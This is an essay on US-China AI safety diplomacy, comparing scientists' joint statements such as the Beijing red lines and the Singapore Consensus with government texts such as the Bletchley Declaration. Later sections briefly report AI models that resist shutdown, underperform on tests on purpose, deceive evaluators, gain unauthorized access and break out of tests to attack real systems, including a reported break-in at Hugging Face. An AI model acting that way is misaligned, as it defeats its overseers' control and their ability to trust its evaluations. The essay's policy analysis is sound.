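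The newspaper also presented "need for international action" as a quotation from the declaration, which does not contain the phrase. It overstated the warning too, since the governments wrote only of a "potential" for catastrophic harm.

Wu's speech had a similar purpose. He asked for more representation of developing countries and promoted three of Xi Jinping's diplomatic programs, the Global Development, Security and Civilization Initiatives. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), carried on the government's Belt and Road website, led with his call for cooperation. More than two years later, Xu's China Daily article *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026) still mentioned that China had signed the "landmark" declaration. The article also praised China's own safety framework and its companies' voluntary commitments.

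Within a day, a party-state newspaper had used a joint text to recommend China's regulatory model abroad. This is a clearer case of legitimization than anything in the coverage of the scientists' statements. But Beijing had also publicly accepted that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Chinese advocates of regulation could quote that to their own officials.

### What a government's name adds

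Wu spoke for the Chinese government, while Xue Lan's and Andrew Yao's closeness to the state is open to dispute. China's listing in the Bletchley Declaration also doesn't depend on Wu's career or private opinions, and it remains on an official British website, where anyone can check it against what China does.

Governments, unlike professors, can also exchange obligations. Each can promise to test its models in return for the same promise from the other, and can withdraw if the other cheats. The governments at Bletchley made little use of this power. They resolved to cooperate, but each state could do so in almost any way it liked, so it would be hard to name a clause that China has broken.

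A government can also refuse to sign, and people will ask it why. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement while the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesperson said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. In a treaty, a state can sometimes also enter a *reservation*, a formal declaration that a clause does not bind it or binds it only in part. Scientists can decline to sign a statement, but few reporters ask them why. A scientist who agrees with most of a statement usually has to sign all of it or none.

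### The official talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first agreed to hold AI talks when Joe Biden and Xi met in San Francisco in November 2023, and their teams met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) credits that round with an agreement later in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The two sides then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

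Donald Trump and Xi revived the dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. China's announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover. Bessent said the aim was to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. The scientists in London had focused on the same threat a month earlier. The overlap may well be a coincidence, because Anthropic's Mythos model had made the subject prominent that spring.

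Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng next discussed AI during economic talks in New York on September 20, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that week, the leaders agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

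The U.S. and Chinese governments did not issue a joint text on AI, and they use different names for the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had chosen that term. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compared the two announcements and also found that Bessent expected to discuss testing models before release, while China's summary did not list the topic. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the September summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

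The gap between the two accounts widened in November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote over a week later that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

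Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. But if a Chinese drone attacked a ship without a human order, the Chinese government could deny making the promise he reported, and the US government would have no common text to cite. Scientists who agree on a written statement have a better record of what they agreed than the two presidents do.

The governments also disagree about global rules. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and called exchanges with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, opposed global rules that might constrain AI. It is unclear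 whether the November round took place separately from the leaders' meeting. As of early December 2026, the revived dialogue had produced two sets of announcements but no joint text.

### The advice to talk but sign nothing

Some Americans think this is how it should stay. In the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the May summit, the free-market think tank welcomed talks but warned against formal limits on AI. Its argument depends on two precedents:

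- In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, while the others had spent years designing fleets around the limits.
- The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. The countries that complied did not notice.

In both cases the party that kept its word ended up worse off. The institute expects compliance to be even harder to verify for AI, because inspectors can weigh a battleship but can't count anything about an AI model that corresponds well to what it can do. A research program that obeys a treaty also looks the same from the outside as one that breaks it.

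The point about verification is strong, and the scientists who want "verifiable" red lines have not yet answered it. The biological weapons precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, so the convention required it to give up little more. The institute's main advice is to sign nothing, but its favorite example of useful contact is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments created in 1963 by signing a memorandum. An AI incident channel would need a similar agreement, if only to define what counts as an incident.

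The institute's underlying objection is to binding limits on American developers. Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor a scientists' statement imposes such limits, so the institute's argument gives no reason to object to either. The argument also doesn't address legitimacy, which a government can give its rival through years of talks, summits and photographs even if it signs nothing.

Former American officials made a more practical case for the talks in July. They argued that discussing safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Among Chinese experts, Xiao Qian, of Fu Ying's center at Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow exchanges on testing and incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not accept compliance rules written by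 the United States alone.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government held the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and again on May 18 and 19, 2026. Each meeting led to a report called the Singapore Consensus. The reports include experts from both countries, but Singapore did not ask either government to agree to them. In 2023, Guest and colleagues had recommended holding dialogues in neutral places, including Singapore.

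*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its fourteen-member steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, as well as Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Brian Tse and Zhou Bowen from China. Zhou had not signed the previous year's statement in Shanghai, which made demands on governments.

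Singaporean officials did much of the organizing. One sat on the steering committee, and four of the seven people in the secretariat came from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The other three came from Concordia AI and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes and of the European Union's AI Office, and two people from CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry. They also include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. No contributor lists a US government agency as an employer.

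All of them took part in an individual capacity, and the lead writers describe the report as "not a policy document". The contributors did not sign it, so a reader cannot tell whether the Huawei engineer supports every priority in the report or only commented on one chapter.

They put their names beside a list of research problems. The 2025 edition covered how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. The 2026 edition also covers how society can withstand failures and misuse, since a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It describes AI systems that undermine human control as already making safety testing difficult. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure someone can interrupt it.

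Some of this is uncomfortable for Chinese developers, many of whom release their models openly. The writers estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and they want more research on how to test, before release, what a malicious user could turn such a model into. They ask for research, whereas the scientists' dialogues asked for laws. They say that better methods will not help unless developers have stronger incentives to use them, and they leave those incentives to governments.

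As host, Singapore received most of the publicity, and if any government gained standing from the exercise, it was probably Singapore's. Its AI Safety Institute published the 2026 report, which carries the country's name and credits Singapore in its opening pages.

### The AIR Net statement

In November 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net) at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations in the Belt and Road Region. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which employs Zeng at its Institute of Automation, started the alliance in 2018. Belt and Road is Xi's program of infrastructure and influence abroad.

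The two men co-chair AIR Net and jointly issued its paper *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025). A list of 30 expert members and seven advisers follows the text. Twenty-two of the members work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, including CAICT's Wei Kai, and Xue is one of the advisers. Of the other eight members, one works at IAPS, the American think tank that published the 2023 guide to dialogues, and another at a Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats. None of the members or advisers is listed as a signatory, so it would be wrong to count them as endorsing the text.

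Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's text contains little to endorse. They wrote that researchers should think about the long term, guard ethical values, take part in making policy and help the public understand AI. They asked no government for anything and did not mention catastrophe, red lines or mandatory tests. Two English versions appear on the same web page. In one, researchers should "support policy implementation", while in the other they should help "calibrate" it, which leaves more room for criticism.

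A Beijing Normal University laboratory whose head belongs to the network posted the statement. The same page describes the Beijing institute for AI safety that Zeng directs, whose aims include helping to "amplify China's voice". That aim fits poorly with the statement's call for researchers to be neutral. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not write the description, but his name lends some standing to whatever appears with it. The conference and the page around the statement probably helped the Chinese institutions more than its contents did.

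The table compares the texts by who backed them and who publicized them. The publicity entries list only the main outlets for each text.

| Text | Host | Who is named | Government attribution | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | British government | 28 countries and the European Union; New Zealand joined later | Full, including China | British government, Western press, Chinese party-state media |
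| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | British government | Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies | Full for those named; China absent | British government |
| US-China AI dialogue, 2026 | The two governments | No joint text | Each government answers for its own account | White House, Bessent, Chinese ministries, Xinhua |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Singapore's government | More than 100 individual contributors in 2026 | None for the contributors' governments; Singapore credited as organizer | Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
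| AIR Net statement, November 2025 | Belt and Road science alliance | Two co-chairs; members listed separately | None | Chinese research institutions |

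## Whether scientists' signatures cost less or more than governments'

A scientist's signature on a text with Beijing may concede more than it seems to, even though a scientist, unlike a government, doesn't speak for a country. Most readers would trust Geoffrey Hinton over a junior minister on the dangers of AI, and no official edits the text on behalf of a Western public before he signs it.

### Why scientists' signatures might cost less

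People in track II talks can have close contacts in government, but Guest and colleagues note that everyone understands them to be speaking in a personal capacity. A statement signed by Yoshua Bengio, for example, does not change Canada's policy towards China. Guest and colleagues advise organizers to make explicit that participants speak only for themselves, and to keep the conversation on AI rather than on relations between countries.

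A scientist's signature also doesn't imply diplomatic recognition of another state. This mattered at Pugwash, where some delegations came from communist countries that the United States did not recognize. It matters less for China, which has had full diplomatic relations with the United States since 1979. A joint statement can still help Beijing gain a reputation for governing AI responsibly, and a famous scientist's signature can help with that as much as a minister's.

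Scientists also have few concessions to offer. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, mention a complaint among American policymakers that the United States has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. Bengio and Stuart Russell cannot lift an export control, so Beijing cannot make that a condition of talking to them. The closest they came to a concession was probably meeting in Shanghai in the same week as the Chinese government's AI conference.

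Scientists who sign a statement can also disown it in an email or criticize the other side the next day, with little consequence. Fu Ying and Bengio argued in public in Paris five months after both had signed in Venice, without causing a diplomatic incident. A government that disowned the Bletchley Declaration would offend the other governments that had adopted it.

A scientists' statement binds nobody, so neither government can be accused of breaking it. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in track II talks, reports that some Chinese analysts fear a future American government could use China's commitments in official agreements as evidence that China was not complying. Beijing therefore has a reason to prefer unofficial texts, though critics have reason to distrust texts that bind nobody.

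### Why they might cost more

Scientists may persuade people whom diplomats cannot. According to Geopolitechs, some people on the American side felt that the two governments' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 had not seriously engaged with the risks of the most advanced AI. They complained privately that Beijing had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials. That complaint would have been harder to make about a scientist like Andrew Yao. Guest and colleagues consider a scientist's authority an advantage because networks of experts seem to have helped countries cooperate on nuclear arms control. But that authority may also lend credibility to the people the scientist signs with.

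In July 2026, Zhong Yan used Hinton's authority in a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Commenting on the incident, Zhong cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes human control completely, and included the doubts of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Zhong then praised Xi Jinping's proposals for governing AI and presented the break-in as proof that American policy gives too little attention to safety.

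Zhong cites Hinton to establish that the danger is real. The commentary attributes Hinton's estimate to his 2025 visit to the Shanghai conference and mentions no joint statement. For an endorsement of Xi's proposals, Zhong cites an official, UN secretary-general António Guterres, who reportedly agreed with them completely.

State permission could give scientists' texts a less visible drawback. If Beijing can stop its scientists from signing but Western governments cannot stop theirs, the public sees only the joint statements that Beijing tolerates, and no Western government has had the same chance to object. Intergovernmental texts don't have this bias, because every government can refuse to adopt them.

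No public evidence shows that any Chinese signatory had to ask the state for permission. Guest and colleagues expected only that closer government ties would limit what Chinese participants could say. They also noted that institutions anywhere may block people from attending, for instance to protect technical secrets, so an American company might refuse permission too. If Beijing did vet the red lines statement, it was not very strict, since it allowed a demand for international audits of Beijing's own rules.

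Scientists also sign without officials to negotiate caveats for them. A British diplomat might have asked for a sentence in the Beijing statement barring governments from using model registration for censorship. But Chinese diplomats would have been negotiating too, and would have wanted their own caveats. At Bletchley, negotiation produced a text repeatedly qualified by "as appropriate", which gave the Chinese government as much discretion as any other signatory.

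Unlike Rishi Sunak, whom British voters could have punished for inviting China, Stuart Russell holds no elected office. Guest and colleagues accept that confidentiality can reduce accountability in harmful ways. They think it is still justified in a small scientific dialogue but might do more harm than good between governments. Paul Berg, who organized the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. He feared that without journalists, the conference could have looked like a secretive meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to accept.

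The AI scientists publish their names and conclusions but keep the discussion private, which is less open than Asilomar. They answer to no voters, but that is not a very serious problem while their proposals bind nobody. Elections are also a crude check on a text like the Bletchley Declaration, which few voters have heard of. Accountability would matter more if a government turned the scientists' proposals into law, but its own officials would then have to answer for them.

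### One word for different kinds of safety

In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, argued that Western researchers were too quick to conclude that China shared their idea of AI safety. Their main evidence included the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024.

Ten of those companies also contributed to a set of "AI safety" standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released the following March. Developers have to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, which must be updated every month. The questions must cover 31 risks, and the list begins with violations of "core socialist values". A body involved in drafting the standards helped write sample questions, some of which test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

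Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none, and their replies described the government as working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model recommended some and praised the government. This test was tiny, but *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang 2026) cites several larger ones that found similar political restrictions.

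The result for Zhipu is relevant to the joint statements because its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing red lines. He endorsed Bengio's idea of safety while his company was making models that satisfied the Chinese regulator's. This is not necessarily dishonest, since a model can both refuse to discuss Taiwan and be unable to copy itself. But a reader who knew only about the signature would misunderstand what Zhipu's safety work involves.

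Chinese makes the confusion easier because 安全, which appears in the Beijing statement's Chinese title, means both "safety" and "security". Geopolitechs describes a similar gap in recent track II talks. Chinese policymakers and industry participants were mainly concerned with chip restrictions, registering models with the regulator and complying with content rules, while the Americans worried about models that deceive people or escape control. Guest and colleagues suggest a glossary of AI safety terms in both languages, noting that a shared glossary seems to have helped the two countries cooperate on nuclear security.

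Scientists who sign a narrow text on catastrophic risk do not endorse any of the political controls. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval refers to the same danger in English and Chinese, and supporting it does not mean approving a list of questions about Taiwan. Colville accepts part of this, writing that scientists and policymakers on both sides are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. He does not mention the dialogues' statements. He criticizes people who assume that two governments want the same thing because they use the same word.

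This defense works well for the red lines, which describe particular things an AI system might do. It works less well for the same IDAIS statement's demand that developers and government funders spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on "safety", because the scientists did not define the word. A Chinese company could count what it pays the people who write its 2,000 questions and claim to be meeting the target. The scientists could have prevented this without mentioning censorship, for example by counting only work on preventing breaches of the red lines.

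Colville also cites Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist who includes authoritarian control of information among AI's catastrophic risks. If Hilton is right, the Beijing statement leaves out a catastrophic risk it should have covered. Most of the signatories seem to define such risks more narrowly. But they called their list "non-exhaustive", so leaving out censorship does not mean they thought it harmless.

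### The Beijing statement and the Bletchley Declaration compared

The Bletchley Declaration and the Beijing statement came out four months apart and cover overlapping dangers. The last column of the table is a judgment of which text had more potential to give the Chinese government unearned standing.

| Feature | Beijing statement (scientists) | Bletchley Declaration (governments) | More unearned standing for Beijing |
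|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 13 people from Chinese institutions | China | Bletchley |
| Scientific prestige | Three Turing Award winners | No individuals named | Beijing |
| Who could refuse the wording | The signatories, and possibly the Chinese state | Every government present | Beijing |
| Demands on China | Registration, red lines and an international audit of its rules | Hardly any that it could clearly fail to meet | Bletchley |
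| Room for China's own approach | Little, if auditors apply global standards | Approaches "may differ" | Bletchley |
| Human rights | Not mentioned | Mentioned, with no specific measure | Beijing, slightly |
| Who answers for the text | The signatories, for themselves | Ministers, in democracies to parliaments and voters | Beijing |
| Known use by party-state media | A passing mention sixteen months later | Praise for China's model within a day | Bletchley |

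The features split evenly, but the last should count for more because it records what party-state media did with a text, while most of the others describe how a text could have helped Beijing. No article like the Global Times's on Bletchley has turned up for the Beijing statement, despite Hinton's signature. Party-state media could have used his prestige, but the statement he signed also demanded that foreigners judge China's rules.

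After the United States restricted exports to the Beijing Academy of AI, the academy cited its international safety dialogues. Beijing therefore got some benefit from the dialogues, but it went to one laboratory, whereas the coverage of Bletchley promoted the whole Chinese system.

The comparison is imperfect because Bletchley was a large public summit and the Beijing meeting was closed. Newspapers would have covered 28 governments more than 24 scientists whatever the texts contained. If a Chinese leader had stood beside Hinton and announced the red lines on television, the last row might look very different.

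China has declined to sign several official texts on AI, so its acceptance of the Bletchley Declaration is some evidence of its position, though it may also reflect how little the declaration required. Wang notes that China did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also refused to endorse a plan for the ethical military use of AI that dozens of countries backed in Seoul in September 2024, and neither China nor the United States joined a declaration on military AI in Spain in early 2026.

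Wang gives an example of how much an official text can conceal. In May 2024 China and France jointly declared that AI should respect linguistic and cultural diversity. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute has since reported that China uses language models in minority languages to increase its surveillance and control of minorities. On this evidence, the French government signed a principle that China violates. The scientists' texts contain nothing as awkward, because they do not praise or describe how any government treats its citizens.

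### Whether Chinese policy has taken up the statements

Some international organizations have clearly used the scientists' work. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites both the Oxford and Beijing statements in its notes. A post in the *Civil society* section of the OECD's AI website credits the dialogues with calling for red lines.

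Chinese official documents contain similar ideas, but it is much harder to say where they came from. The most detailed example is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published on September 14, 2026. The committee warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people may not be able to foresee or control the result. The risks it lists include models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive their evaluators, hide what they can do or attack computer systems on their own initiative. At least four of the five Beijing red lines therefore have some counterpart in the framework. The committee also wants research on common rules for catastrophic risks.

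In these passages, however, the committee describes risks that developers and regulators should manage, whereas the scientists wanted to forbid the systems. It also calls AI innovation the "first priority". Its list of dangers includes models that produce illegal information, a category that in China covers a good deal of political speech. The framework therefore includes both the kind of safety that concerns Bengio and the kind that concerns Colville, without distinguishing between them.

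The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says that the series of frameworks implements the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023. It names two state bodies that helped write the new version and does not mention the dialogues. The initiative cannot have drawn on a joint statement, because China's foreign ministry published the initiative on October 20, the last day of the Ditchley meeting and eleven days before the organizers released the Oxford statement.

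Chinese officials had talked about losing control of AI even earlier. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that humanity must be able to press a stop button. MIRI quotes his remarks, along with a warning about human extinction that Zeng Yi gave, apparently at the same briefing. Zeng and his colleagues may well have influenced officials, but they evidently did not need a joint statement to reach them.

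The strongest official language came in the Qiushi essay of 16 November 2026. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website ran the passage again eleven days later. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it does not call for slowing down.

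Qing also wants governments to draw safety "red lines" for AI. The phrase is weak evidence of influence, because Chinese officials have long used it for other limits, such as the minimum area of farmland. The rest of the essay differs greatly from the Beijing statement. Qing asks governments to let each country choose how it regulates AI and not to impose a single template, which would rule out the scientists' international audits. The essay recommends starting cooperation in less sensitive areas, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It credits the UN, the G20, BRICS and other groups of governments with acting on AI, but doesn't mention Bletchley or the dialogues.

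The framework, Qing's essay and the July commentary all contain nearly the same passage about building systems of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. The passage comes from Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on July 17, 2026. If officials had borrowed wording from the scientists' joint statements in the same way, a careful reader could probably tell, but neither the essay nor the commentary contains a comparable passage from one.

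It is still unclear who influenced Xi's speech. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reported that senior officials heard the red lines directly in March 2024. Xue Lan also advises the cabinet. Zhang Ya-Qin claimed that China's government had used the dialogues' statements, and it may have done so in a private briefing that no outsider has seen.

But recent events alone explain much of the change. The standards committee, citing industry reports, describes models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly in tests or broke out of a test to attack real systems. On the day the framework appeared, The Straits Times reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers about human extinction had drawn attention in China. An official who followed the news that summer had plenty of reasons to worry about deceptive AI, whether or not he had read what Hinton and Yao signed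 in 2024.

### When uptake is a benefit and when it is borrowed credit

If Chinese regulators did get the idea of testing for deception from the scientists, the Western signatories would have achieved their aim. A Chinese model that cannot hide its abilities from its testers is less dangerous to everyone. The Chinese government would also gain standing, since it could say its rules follow the advice of the world's leading AI researchers.

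Beijing would deserve the credit it gained from the scientists' signatures to the extent that its rules did what they wanted, but not if it used that credit to defend things they had never supported. Framework 3.0 would make this easy because it covers deceptive models, illegal content and complaints about other countries' export controls. An official could quote Hinton on deception and let listeners assume that he approved of the rest.

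Wang argues that Beijing's texts on AI help normalize the idea that governance should put state authority before individual rights. Qing's essay combines red lines with that idea. A government could adopt the scientists' vocabulary but insist on its sovereign right to decide how to apply it. It would then get credit for their strictest demand while refusing the audits that made the demand strict.

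Beijing's policy documents do not cite the statements, so the scientists' names have so far added little credibility to its policies. The lack of citations also means the scientists cannot show that they influenced those policies.

### How American advocates use Chinese scientists' words

Like Chinese officials, MIRI presents scientists' warnings as a credit to China. It wants an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, which would need China, so it has to persuade Americans that Beijing might accept one. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* opens by claiming that Beijing has shown itself ready to work with other countries on governing AI for most of the past decade.

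As evidence of a desire to coordinate, MIRI cites speeches by Xi, Premier Li Qiang and other officials, along with remarks by Zeng, Yao and Xue, though it distinguishes the government from "prominent figures". It quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people and lists two open letters on AI risk that Zeng signed. These are good evidence of what Zeng and Yao believe but much weaker evidence of what China's government would agree to, since neither man can commit it to anything.

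Some of the quotations fit the argument poorly. MIRI includes Xue's remark to Senator Sanders that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be, which criticizes cooperation so far. It quotes Framework 3.0's warning about self-improving AI but not the priority given to innovation, and it leaves out the international texts that China has declined to sign. These omissions are natural in a memo about promising signs, but an American official who read nothing else would get too favorable an impression.

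MIRI has become more careful about interpreting Xi. In the July 2026 version, it introduced a quotation from him by writing that he had warned AI "could escape human control". By October it had removed that explanation and kept only the quotation, which was sensible because "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy.

The memo may still give Beijing some unearned standing. It presents China as a willing partner to readers in Washington, where that view is unpopular, yet none of the statements it quotes commits Beijing to letting outsiders check Chinese models. Beijing's critics could also use the memo as a list of official promises to hold against the Chinese government.

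MIRI cites none of the dialogues' statements, even though Zeng, Xue and Yao all signed the Beijing red lines, which are far more specific than the remarks it quotes. It instead cites the Bletchley Declaration as a joint text, noting that the United States and China both signed it.
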